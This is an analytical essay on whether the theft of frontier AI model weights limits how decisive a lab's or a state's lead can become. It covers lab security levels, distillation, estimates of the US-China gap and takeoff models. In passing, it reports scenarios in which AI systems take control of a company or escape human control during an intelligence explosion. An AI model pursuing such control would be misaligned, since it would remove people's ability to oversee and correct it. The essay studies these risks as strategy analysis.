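# Can a frontier AI lead become decisive before the model weights are stolen?

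## What is the argument that theft caps an AI lead?

Some people fear that one AI developer, or the state behind it, will get so far ahead that nobody can catch up or resist. According to the theft cap argument, this is unlikely because an AI model is a computer file that spies can steal, and a rival that steals the leader's best model has caught up. On this view, a lead can last no longer than it takes a rival to steal the model and put the copy to work.

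### What a thief would take

The file holds the model weights, the many numbers that training adjusts repeatedly until the model can write, reason and program. These numbers contain all of the trained model's abilities, so anyone who has them and enough suitable chips can run the model without the training data or the people who built it.

Copying a model's weights costs almost nothing compared with creating them. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024. Only about $500 million of that went on the final training runs for released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and basic research. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025, according to press reports collected by Epoch AI. By the third quarter of 2026 it was spending nearly $10 billion a quarter on computing and infrastructure, according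 to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, though that total presumably includes the cost of serving customers.

A thief who steals the weights gets the product of all this spending, including the money spent on failed experiments, but does not learn which experiments failed or how to build the next model.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that a thief also escapes the legal and commercial pressures that make a company deploy its model with some care. The same report found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, so the argument for a cap rests on what states could do and would want to do. Even so, in *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), industry leaders, officials and other experts ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets as the most important way to make AI more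 secure.

### Leads, gaps and decisive advantages

A lead here is the calendar time a rival would need to reach the leader's current capability. A capability gap is how much better the leader's AI is at one moment, naturally measured in years of progress at the recent rate. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports both. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to use, have trailed the best closed models by about four months, or roughly 8 points on Epoch's combined index of benchmark scores. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

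The difference between a lead measured in time and one measured in progress matters little at a steady pace, when a four-month lead is four months of progress. It matters more if progress speeds up. If AI improved ten times as fast as it recently has, a four-month lead would be worth more than three years of progress at the old rate. Most claims that a short lead could be decisive depend on converting time into progress this way.

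"Decisive" has a demanding meaning in this literature. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) defines a decisive strategic advantage as technological and other superiority large enough for "complete world domination". Being richer or better armed than everyone else falls well short of that. According to Katja Grace's summary of the chapter in *Superintelligence 7* (2014), Bostrom asked whether some project would gain this advantage and, separately, whether it would use it to set up a "singleton", a single decision-making authority over the whole world.

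Bostrom thought people might well hold back where a superintelligent machine would not. One reason is ordinary caution: Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* gives the example of staking everything one owns on an even chance of doubling it, which few people would do. The standard case is the United States after 1945. The blogger pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, describes a period from the late 1940s to the mid-1950s when only the Americans had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them. Some senior officers wanted a preventive war. Eisenhower recoiled from the number of dead, the Soviet programme went ahead with help from its spies, and the chance passed. (Whether the United States could really have dominated the world at that point is another matter, and some of Grace's readers doubted it.)

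Pimpale concludes from cases like this that the definition should include political will, because a weapon its owner would never use gives no decisive advantage. That view has some merit, but Bostrom's separation of the advantage from the will to use it is more useful for thinking about theft. An advantage that its holder declines to use lasts only until a rival has the same thing, so a leader who hesitates uses up the limited time before theft ends the lead. Even the will to act may not be enough. An essay on Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* page argues that powerful states with a wonder-weapon would still face real limits on turning military strength into the political results they want.

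### The argument, step by step

The clearest statement of the cap comes from two philosophers, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*. They are arguing against the idea that a country should rush to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the best humans at every kind of mental work, before its rivals do. Part of their case is that the prize may not be there to win. Laid out as premises, the part about theft runs roughly like this:

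1. A decisive strategic advantage requires a large capability gap over the strongest rival. Being slightly ahead is not enough.
2. AI developers cannot currently stop a capable state from stealing their weights, and are unlikely to be able to soon.
3. A rival who steals the weights, and who is skilled enough to use and improve the model, has caught up.
4. So a large capability gap is unlikely to open, and a decisive strategic advantage is unlikely too.

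The view that a decisive lead requires a large gap comes from picturing AI as advancing through many small steps, none of which need be decisive. Sotala disputes this requirement in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, arguing that a modest edge in one crucial ability might be enough if attack is easier than defence in that field.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum base their claim about security on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND. At the top level, a developer can withstand the most determined operations of the best-resourced states. They place AI companies at level two or three and doubt that the companies could reach level four or five within a few months.

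Although they put the condition about skill in brackets, it matters a lot, because a state that has the weights but lacks the chips or the engineers has gained little. They add in a footnote that this obstacle may shrink, because AI can itself supply some of the expertise needed to host a stolen model. They also mention there that distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, can narrow a lead without theft of the weights.

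The premises cover whether a state can steal the weights, but not when it will or what the leader will have done by then. If the theft comes after two years and the leader needed only one to put itself beyond challenge, the conclusion can be false even if every premise about security and skill is true. A stolen copy is also only as good as the model was on the day of the theft, while the leader keeps working on its models.

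Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call their considerations inconclusive and acknowledge that AI might help developers defend themselves well enough to prevent theft. In their payoff table, their doubts about a decisive advantage lower the value of racing alone only from 4 to 3, which equals the value when nobody races.

They also address the objection that an intelligence explosion (AI improving AI, each generation speeding up the next) could quickly open a huge gap. Their main answer is that such an explosion would make humans more likely to lose control of the AI, in which case no country would hold the advantage. That may well be right, and it is a good reason not to race, but it doesn't show that theft would limit a leader who stayed in control and moved fast enough.

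### The claim that months could be enough

The best-known version of the opposing view comes from former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, in *The free world must prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological lead over Iraq in the Gulf War, which he put at 20 to 30 years, because AI would compress decades of military research into a few years.

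He called it "plausible" that a lead of mere months could be decisive, but only if there is a rapid intelligence explosion, since a few months might then separate roughly human-level AI from something far beyond it.

In the same chapter, Aschenbrenner also warns that unless American labs improve their security, China could steal the weights of an automated AI researcher and start its own intelligence explosion. China might finish first if it took less care. He therefore agrees with Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum that, under current security, theft could wipe out a lead. He concludes that the labs should improve their security and keep racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the labs can be secured in time, and think the race is a mistake anyway.

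Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage", because AI systems can eventually help to make smarter ones. He called this "at least the possibility", said it was unclear whether American dominance would last, and was describing only a world in which China fails to get millions of advanced chips. If China did get them, he expected two AI powers and thought China might well pull ahead. The essay argues for export controls and does not discuss stolen weights, but the condition about chips matters for theft too, because a thief without the chips to run the model at scale is in much the same position as a rival who could not build it.

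*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) groups such views as the "dominance doctrine". Its central idea is that once AI does most of the work of AI research, any gap between the leader and the rest can only grow, so even a small lead becomes insurmountable. The paper cites Amodei's phrase in support but leaves out his conditions. It also quotes Anthropic's prediction, from a pitch deck, that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in later cycles. It is early to judge that prediction, but the four-month gap that Epoch AI measured does not look much like such a lead.

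Even if the lead compounds in this way, the automated researcher that drives it is in the weights. A thief who takes them gets the source of the leader's progress along with its current results, which is what worried Aschenbrenner. Compounding progress therefore doesn't defeat the theft cap on its own. It helps the leader do more before the theft, but the leader still has to turn that into an advantage that a copy of the weights cannot undo.

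An older reason to doubt that a lead would become decisive applies even if no one steals the weights. In a guest contribution to Grace's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano observed that new technologies usually spread before a small group can use them to dominate. He reckoned that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need a roughly 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. By the same arithmetic, a company spending $40 billion a year, about Anthropic's current rate for compute, would need a 250-fold rise, which is far less implausible but still enormous. On this view, theft speeds up a spread that would happen anyway.

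### A test with three quantities

The disagreement is easier to handle as a comparison of times, counted from the day the leader first has the model. The theft cap holds if *T* > *L* + *A* and fails if *T* is shorter than that sum, where *T* is the time the leader needs to make its advantage irreversible, *L* is the theft lag and *A* is the absorption time.

- **Theft lag** is the time between the leader having a model and a rival holding a stolen copy of it. It depends on how well the developer guards the weights and how hard a state tries to get them.
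- **Absorption time** is how long the rival then needs to run the copy at scale and profit from it. Chips and engineers matter most here, but there are humbler delays too. In the discussion under Grace's post, Daniel Filan pointed out that a rival may take a while to accept that its own approach is losing, and that the leader's code may suit only the leader's computers.
- **Time to irreversibility** is how long the leader needs to reach a position that a rival running the same model could no longer undo. It includes the research, the building of whatever the research makes possible, and the decision to act. pimpale has a close relative of it in "breakout time", meaning how long someone would have to control a superintelligence to gain a decisive advantage from it.

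A hypothetical example shows why none of these factors settles the matter alone. If a rival steals the model after six months and needs four more to make good use of it, the leader has ten months. That is too short if the leader needs two years to make its advantage irreversible, but long enough if it needs eight months. If the leader needs two years but better security delays the theft to two years as well, the rival is ready in month 28, four months too late. A chip shortage that stretched the rival's absorption time from four months to twenty would have a similar effect without any improvement in security, since the rival would be ready in month 26.

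The sum of theft lag and absorption time is only an upper limit on how long the lead lasts. If a rival would build an equally good model on its own in four months, the lead ends then, however good the leader's security is. Theft therefore matters most when the lead would otherwise have been long.

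## How long are frontier leads, and how soon would theft end them?

In late 2026 the American lead over China is probably about six months, though serious estimates range from a couple of weeks to nine months. It is much harder to estimate how soon a model's weights would be stolen, because nobody has publicly confirmed such a theft.

### Estimates of the American lead

Western experts generally put the United States around six months ahead, according to *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (Volz and Metz, New York Times, September 2026). *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (Axios) reported that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said in June that the lead was only six to nine months. Outsiders cannot check a figure like his, which may draw on information the public lacks, but they can check estimates based on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks).

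The most careful of these estimates comes from CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. CAISI assumes a model's chance of solving a task depends only on the model's ability minus the task's difficulty, and it estimates both from a large table of benchmark results. It then finds when the best American model had the same ability as the Chinese one. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

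Epoch AI, using a similar statistical method for its Capabilities Index, found that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average between 2023 and the end of 2025. The gap was never shorter than four months and once reached 14. Britain's AI Security Institute looked only at hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It found that the best Chinese open-weight models of spring 2026 matched closed models four to seven months older. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

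In July the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, and for a few weeks many people thought China had caught up with the US. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) was typical. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that Kimi K3 had overturned the conventional wisdom that China lagged by six to eight months, and Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* put the new gap at a couple of weeks. Zvi Mowshowitz disagreed in *On Kimi K3*. He thought the model was at least four months behind, and his median guess was six.

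Government testers soon found some evidence for his view. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached between step 28 and 29. In a separate test of 41 software flaws, the best American models carried out the most serious kind of attack on an average of 20 flaws, and Kimi K3 on none.

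### Why the estimates disagree

Much of the disagreement is about which tests to use. The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, measured Kimi K3 on two popular indices just after its release. Kimi K3 trailed the US frontier by 1.2 to 1.6 months on the index from Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, and by 4.4 to 5.3 months on Epoch AI's index. More than half of the Artificial Analysis index consists of agent tasks and short coding problems, where Chinese developers have concentrated their effort. Epoch AI's index covers a wider range of abilities and gives more weight to hard tasks.

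Developers also choose flattering tests. DeepSeek's own results made V4 Pro look about two months behind instead of eight. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing any results and included two that the developers could not have trained on.

Many news reports state the gap between US and Chinese AI as a percentage, which makes it sound smaller than it is. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, down from 9% in May, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). Stanford's AI Index had it at 2.7% in the spring, Caixin Global (2026) reported, and by October China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3%. A percentage gap in test scores doesn't show how long the lead is. On Epoch AI's index, the American model Claude Fable 5 scored 163 and Kimi K3 scored 158, a gap of 3%, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier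 Models*, from the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank. Epoch AI calculated that the best score on this index has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, so a five-point gap equals a little over four months of progress.

Even this conversion is rough. scaling01 estimated Kimi K3's score at 155.5, not 158, a difference that corresponds to two months. The rate of progress is uncertain too. Epoch AI's 2026 comparison of open and closed models equated 8 points with four months, which implies that the frontier was rising about 24 points a year.

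Most published figures for the gap look backward, measuring how long ago the leader was where the rival is now. The lead that matters for the theft cap looks forward, to when the rival will reach today's frontier. The two are equal only if both sides keep moving at the same steady pace. scaling01 also estimated the forward gap, using Mythos Preview, the strong model that Anthropic made available to a limited group in April 2026. If Moonshot and Z.AI kept to their recent trends, they would match it after about nine months, with a plausible range of roughly seven to twelve. This is a forecast, so it is less certain than the backward figure.

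Recent news suggests that the forward gap is growing. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's newer model a score of 166 on Epoch AI's index, eight points above Kimi K3. In late November, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Z.AI had missed the planned November release of its next flagship model, which might now slip into 2027. Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to twelve or more if it lost all access to computing power abroad. Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) put the possible lag at up to nine months.

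### Models that nobody outside has tested

Nearly all of these figures compare released models. Developers have their best models for some time before releasing them, and a thief could steal the weights during that time.

Anthropic's employees had access to a model called Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it on 7 April, according to scaling01, who adds that it may not have been the same version. Governments can lengthen the delay. In June the US Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company shut off access for everyone, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. scaling01 suspected that Kimi K3 looked so close to American models in July partly because American labs were holding back their strongest systems.

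Chinese labs may also have very good private models. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios this was "quite possible." The gap between the best model inside an American lab and the best inside a Chinese one could therefore be wider or narrower than the public gap. It seems more likely to be wider, because Chinese developers have mostly gained attention and customers by releasing their models quickly, but nobody outside the labs can be sure.

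If a lab keeps a model from competitors and customers for six months, spies may still be able to steal it during that time, so those months count toward the theft lag.

### How well the labs guard the weights

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Sella Nevo and colleagues, 2024) introduced a five-level security scale that ranks labs by the strongest attacker they can withstand. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario about how advanced AI might arrive, describes the levels roughly as follows.

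| Security level | Strongest attacker the lab can withstand | Attacker's budget | Length of operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 | Days |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 | Weeks |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled insiders | Up to $1 million | Months |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by state agencies | Up to $10 million | About a year |
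| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Up to $1 billion | Several years |

State agencies run more than a hundred SL4-type operations every year, each with a team of about a hundred, whereas an SL5 attacker has about a thousand people with skills years ahead of anything public. If a government came to believe that a particular AI model would decide the balance of power, it would presumably mount an SL5-type operation to steal it.

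In April 2025 Dean placed OpenAI and Anthropic at SL2, mainly because about a thousand employees at each could work with the weights, and thought Google might be at SL3. He expected the leading companies to reach SL3 in 2026. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give a similar rating of SL2 or SL3. These are outsiders' judgements, and the companies may have improved faster than Dean expected, but SL3 is still two levels below what a lab needs to stop a determined state.

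RAND's security levels do not specify a time period, so they cannot directly show how soon theft would happen. Dean's version adds one: a lab has reached a level if it has a 95% chance of stopping the matching class of attacker from stealing its weights within two months. If such an attacker kept trying all year, and each two-month period carried the same 5% risk, the lab would have about a 74% chance of keeping its weights secure for the whole year. The definition does not cover attackers above the lab's level.

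In Dean's scenario, China steals the leading American model in early 2027, when China is about six months behind. He assumes that a top-priority government effort would need about twelve months to raise a lab from SL3 to SL5. Security professionals whom the AI 2027 team polled at workshops also thought that SL5 would take more than six months and need government help, and they largely agreed that a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030. People who attend AI security workshops may be unusually worried about AI security. If Dean is right about the timeline, a lab with a six-month lead that waits until the lead is important to start this work would finish after the lead had ended.

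Ideas may be even harder to protect than weights. A frontier model's weights take up about two terabytes, while a valuable research insight may fit in a paragraph that an employee can remember. Dean assumed that about 0.5% of the staff with access were leaking to the other side, similar to the proportion of spies on the Manhattan Project. A rival with such a source would learn some things that the weights don't contain, including how to build the next model.

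The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed theft of model weights, and as far as the public knows, that is still true. The prominent American accusations of 2026 concern distillation instead. This is only weak evidence that labs are safe, because a thief would keep quiet and a victim might not know, or might not want investors to know. Dean assumed that the US government would notice a theft within a month, but the public record would look the same if the companies had failed to notice one.

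### Distillation as a faster, partial leak

Distillation gets round all of these defences because the rival trains on the stronger model's answers, which the developer sells, and never needs the weights. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, explains that a rival can have the stronger model write training examples, clean up data or grade the weaker model's answers. All of this also saves computing time on the rival's own scarce chips.

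According to SCSP's report, Anthropic attributed at least 44.8 million exchanges with its Claude models, made through about 49,000 fraudulent accounts, to four Chinese companies. More than half came from operators it linked to Alibaba, in about six weeks. These are Anthropic's allegations, and nobody independent has verified the counts. CNAS cites an estimate that an earlier set of 16 million exchanges contained between 150 and 400 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. By comparison, Epoch AI estimated that the worked examples DeepSeek used to train its R1 model contained 6.4 billion tokens.

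Distillation is also very quick. When Anthropic released a new model during one of these campaigns, the Chinese company MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A rival can only distil a model it can query, so a leader can prevent distillation by keeping its best model inside the company. But the leader would give up the revenue from that model, and the weights could still be stolen.

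Distillation also produces an incomplete copy. The Decoder suggested that this might help explain why Kimi K3 did so much worse at hacking than its general scores implied. This is plausible, since the public versions of the American models have safeguards that limit help with hacking, so a rival cannot learn much about it from their answers.

On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). In talks that July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. They have a point, since American companies routinely distil their own models and the practice is not in itself illegal. The American complaint is about false accounts and broken terms of service.

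One unnamed US official told Reuters, for *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), that Washington saw distillation as the main reason China had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. CNAS, which considers the threat serious, concedes that nobody can currently measure how much of China's catching-up distillation explains. A proper test would train the same Chinese model with and without the distilled data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and require data that outsiders do not have.

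Benchmark results are also inconclusive. Chinese models do better on science and coding than on abstract puzzles, which we would expect if their developers had copied the skills that are easy to copy, but also if they had simply worked hardest on the skills that customers pay for.

CNAS argues instead that these companies compete fiercely and have spent a great deal on distillation, so it would be odd if it did not work. The spending shows that they value distillation, but it could be worth the money and still explain only a month or two of progress. The delay at Z.AI is probably better evidence. A person familiar with the matter told The Business Times that improved safeguards against distillation were part of the reason its flagship model was late. If the Chinese labs slow down noticeably over the next year, distillation probably accounted for much of their progress, though new chip restrictions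 arrived at almost the same time as the safeguards and will make the cause harder to identify.

### Better hacking and better defence

AI could change the theft lag in either direction. The UK institute measures a model's hacking ability by how long a human expert would need for the tasks the model can complete alone. In November 2025 it estimated that this time was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models then exceeded that trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The revision raises the implied yearly growth from nearly threefold to nearly sixfold.

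RAND defined its security levels (SLs) by what attackers could do with a given budget and staff. If AI does the work of expert hackers, a $1 million operation may achieve what once took $10 million, so a lab could drop from SL4 to SL3 with its defences unchanged.

The defender, though, has the better AI. While its lead lasts, it can search its own systems for weaknesses with a model the attacker doesn't have, and the results for Kimi K3 suggest that this difference is real. Dean also expected that once AI does most of the research, a company would need to give fewer people access to its secrets, with the number falling from about 2,000 to 200 and then to 100. He expected weights to grow through early 2027 as well, and larger files are harder to steal unnoticed.

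The balance seems likely to meaningfully favour the attacker at first, because a state can combine somewhat weaker AI with its own experts and with human agents, whom software patches can't remove. The balance may shift later if companies do rebuild their systems and shrink their staff. That may come too late, since the lead is only about six months long and Dean's best case for full protection takes about a year.

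### An expected lag is only an average

Suppose that the theft lag averages six months. The figure is an assumption, chosen because it makes the arithmetic easy and is about as long as the lead itself. Suppose also that theft is equally likely at every moment until it happens. The chance that a rival has not yet stolen the model after *t* months is then

P(no theft by month *t*) = e^(−*t*/6)

This gives about a 61% chance that the weights have not been stolen after three months, 37% after six and 14% after twelve. Half of thefts would come within the first 4.2 months, but a few very late ones pull the average up to six.

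In the earlier example, where the rival took four months to put its copy to use, a leader that needed eight months seemed to have two months to spare. That leader succeeds only if the theft takes longer than four months, and the chance of that is 51% if the lag before theft averages six months. A leader that needed fourteen months seemed certain to fail, but it would succeed 19% of the time.

A lead can end through theft or through the rival catching up on its own, whichever comes first. If the rival would take six months to catch up and could use a stolen copy at once, the lead would last 3.8 months on average and six at most.

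This calculation is weak because it assumes a constant risk of theft. A lab's security is either good or bad to begin with, and outsiders don't know which. Suppose there is an even chance that the rival already has a way in. If it does, theft takes two months on average, and if it doesn't, theft takes ten. The overall average is still six months, but the risk is no longer constant over time.

| Chance of no theft after | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
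|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant risk | 61% | 37% | 14% | 2% |
| Even chance of good or bad security | 48% | 30% | 15% | 5% |

Early theft and a very long delay before theft both become more likely. Compared with the simple formula's estimate, the odds would be worse for a leader planning on three months of safety and slightly better, though still poor, for one that needed two years.

The risk of theft can also change over time. It might start low and climb, because a rival may put little effort into stealing a model until it learns how good the model is, and a large operation takes a while to prepare. It might fall if the leader discovers an attempt and tightens its security. The theft lags of successive models are also linked, because a spy who has stolen one model may still be in place when the lab finishes the next, and could steal that one within days.

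## How large a capability gap does a lead of a few months represent?

Theft limits how many months a leader stays ahead. How far ahead it gets in those months depends on how fast AI is improving at the time.

### Takeoffs and the usual lag

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compared the length of a takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it, with the usual time gap between rival projects. He estimated this gap from six technologies that both Cold War superpowers wanted. The slower side, often with help from spies, trailed by very roughly 49 months on the fission bomb, 36 on the fusion bomb, 4 on satellites, 1 on human spaceflight, 4 on intercontinental missiles, and 60 on missiles carrying several independently aimed warheads.

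If a takeoff lasts only days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before a second one starts. If it lasts decades, several projects will go through it at the same time and none will get far enough ahead to dominate. Bostrom's case, as summarised in *Superintelligence 6*, allowed for a takeoff lasting anywhere from minutes to years.

Bostrom thought a takeoff of medium length could go either way, and gave an example with a six-month lead. In it, each takeoff lasts a year. An AI needs nine months to reach the point where it does most of the work of improving itself, and three more to become a strong superintelligence. The leader therefore finishes three months before its rival reaches the nine-month point. Although the two takeoffs overlap for six months, he expected the leader to gain a decisive advantage.

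A recent economic model puts numbers on this. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, imagines an 18-month takeoff that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Capability runs from 0 to 1 over this period. The first half of the scale takes about 15 months and the second half about three, because better AI speeds up research and the supply of chips keeps growing. Solving Gan's equation for the leader gives its capability after *t* months:

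F(*t*) = −log₁₀[1 − 0.492 × (2^(*t*/12) − 1)]

A follower that stayed six months behind on this path would trail by 0.06 at the start. When the leader reached 1, the follower would be at 0.29, so the gap would have grown about twelvefold, to 0.71. Gan's figures describe a scenario and are not estimates, but in any takeoff that speeds up, the gap will widen even if the lead in months stays the same.

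### The 30-year argument

*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that one project could win even without a sudden explosion in AI capabilities. Kokotajlo, an AI researcher who later led the AI 2027 scenario, accepted Christiano's forecast that advanced AI would arrive like the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster, with many firms and countries advancing together. Many people thought this forecast ruled out a decisive advantage, because no single project could discover more than the rest of the world combined.

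He first argued that on several occasions in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world of 30 years earlier. He suggested imagining the Germany of 1939 transported back to 1910. He concluded that a 30-year technological lead was once enough to conquer the world, though the history may or may not support this.

He then assumed that the lead a country needs shrinks in proportion as progress speeds up. If a country needed a 30-year lead at the original pace, it would need three years if progress were 10 times faster, and 0.3 years, or less than four months, if it were 100 times faster.

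Kokotajlo argued that one project might keep such a lead because it can use everything the rest of the world publishes as well as whatever it keeps to itself. The project with the most unpublished ideas therefore has the most to work with, even if everyone else together discovers far more. He expected spying and leaks to become only a little faster, since people would still work in ordinary human institutions. He noted that the Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. He also thought investors would fund a secretive project for about five years. He put the chance that a soft takeoff would give one project a decisive advantage at 30% or more.

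In his illustrative story, a one-year lead narrows to six months, which he equates with 15 to 150 years of industrial-era progress. At 10 to 100 times the industrial-era pace, six months would equal 5 to 50 years. His figures imply progress 30 to 300 times as fast, so he either made a mistake or assumed that progress had accelerated further by then. The difference matters because today's American lead is about six months. For six months to equal 30 years, progress would have to be 60 times as fast.

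### Leads in ideas and leads in time

A few months later, Kokotajlo found a bigger mistake that he said his commenters had missed. He explained it in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage).

Kokotajlo had confused two ways of measuring a lead. One counts private ideas, so a project with 100 is 90 ahead of a project with 10. The other measures how long the second project would need to reach the number of ideas the first has now. If everyone starts innovating ten times as fast, a stock of private ideas that used to represent a three-year lead represents less than four months, so a leader that wants to stay three years ahead must make its stock ten times as large. Kokotajlo had assumed that a leader could simply keep its three-year lead. He now thought that keeping it through a soft takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a 3-year lead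 into a 30-year lead during the twentieth century.

His toy model shows when this happens. Each project discovers ideas at a rate proportional to the number of ideas it can use. If every project keeps all its discoveries secret, they all follow the same accelerating curve, some starting later than others. One project's lead over another in ideas keeps growing, while its lead in time stays the same. Kokotajlo compared them to two identical cars accelerating up a motorway ramp three seconds apart. The distance between the cars grows, but they are still three seconds apart at the top.

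Amadori and colleagues describe the dominance doctrine as holding that any gap can only grow once AI does the research. That fits this case if "gap" means the difference in capability, but the lead in time stays the same.

Suppose the leader makes only 10% of its new discoveries itself and gets the other 90% from public sources. Kokotajlo compared this to a strong wind pushing two cars equally. The distance between the cars grows slightly, but the time the second car needs to cover that distance shrinks dramatically.

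For example, suppose two projects each gain about 100 ideas a year, nearly all of them public, and one is 50 private ideas ahead. That is a six-month lead. If research speeds up tenfold everywhere, both gain about 1,000 ideas a year, and a 50-idea lead amounts to only 18 days. The leader's lab also discovers ten times as much, but so does its rival's, so the gap in private ideas grows slowly.

Katja Grace made a similar point in 2014 about Bostrom's account of AI takeoff. She noted that until an AI does most of the work of improving itself, most of its improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast.

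Kokotajlo concluded that his original argument was wrong and that a takeoff spread over many projects tends to prevent a decisive advantage. He still thought that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain one. The 30% is a guess, but it is reasonable to think that a larger share makes a decisive advantage more likely. His correction is weaker when most progress happens inside one lab than when most of it is public.

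Frontier AI seems to be moving away from the 90% case. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2016) described most leading developers as highly open, with researchers regularly publishing their latest work. Labs now publish much less. If AI systems take over the research inside one company, nearly all of the resulting progress will be private, and a rival without access to it will at best stay a fixed time behind. Shared improvements in chips and published research still help everyone, and distillation helps the follower in particular.

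In Gan's model, by contrast, the follower's outside ideas come from the leader, so it gets fewer of them as it catches up. At the start, those ideas account for 81% of its progress. If the leader stopped, a follower six months behind would need 12 months to catch up. That estimate comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of diffusion in the model to match it. When Gan gives the follower as much compute as the leader, the catch-up time falls to 4.4 months. A rival six months behind on the usual backward-looking measure could therefore need anywhere from about four months to a year to reach today's frontier, depending largely on its compute.

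### A country or a company?

Christiano, whose forecast Kokotajlo had borrowed, accepted more of the argument than Kokotajlo expected. The *Review* quotes him agreeing that it "wouldn't be crazy for a major world power to pull ahead" and eventually win a war easily. He also expected this to take less time as economic and technological progress accelerated.

His doubts were about a single firm. A company that hoards its inventions gives up the money it could earn by selling them, which it needs to buy chips and other people's technology. Competitors that do sell their inventions can then outgrow it. In the discussion under Grace's post, he also wrote that a firm that came to dominate the economy was much more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to start seizing other people's. He allowed for one exception, which he considered unlikely. If AI research suddenly and unexpectedly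 became most of what the world valued, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might end up with 90%.

Kokotajlo replied that he was imagining a company capturing the US government through lobbying, activism and "maybe some skullduggery", not going to war with it. He usually imagined this happening after its own AIs had taken control of the company.

Christiano's scepticism therefore gives the theft cap less support than it might seem. The rivals that matter most for theft are the United States and China, and a state can fund a secret project from taxes without selling anything. On his view, one state's lead over another could become decisive if it lasted, so it matters a great deal whether theft would end it.

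### The same lead at three speeds

If the speed of progress is constant, the capability gap is the length of the lead multiplied by that speed. The table gives the gap for a six-month lead, measured in years of progress at the recent rate. It also gives the time a leader needs to open a three-year gap if it starts level with its rival.

| Speed of progress | Gap from a six-month lead | Time to get three years ahead of a rival that stands still | Time to get three years ahead of a rival moving at the recent rate |
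|---|---|---|---|
| Recent rate | 0.5 years | 36 months | Never |
| 2 times | 1 year | 18 months | 36 months |
| 10 times | 5 years | 3.6 months | 4 months |

Forecasts of AI-driven progress commonly use a tenfold speedup. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a case in which AI does all the research and completes a decade of AI development in a year, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts a century of general technological progress in under ten years.

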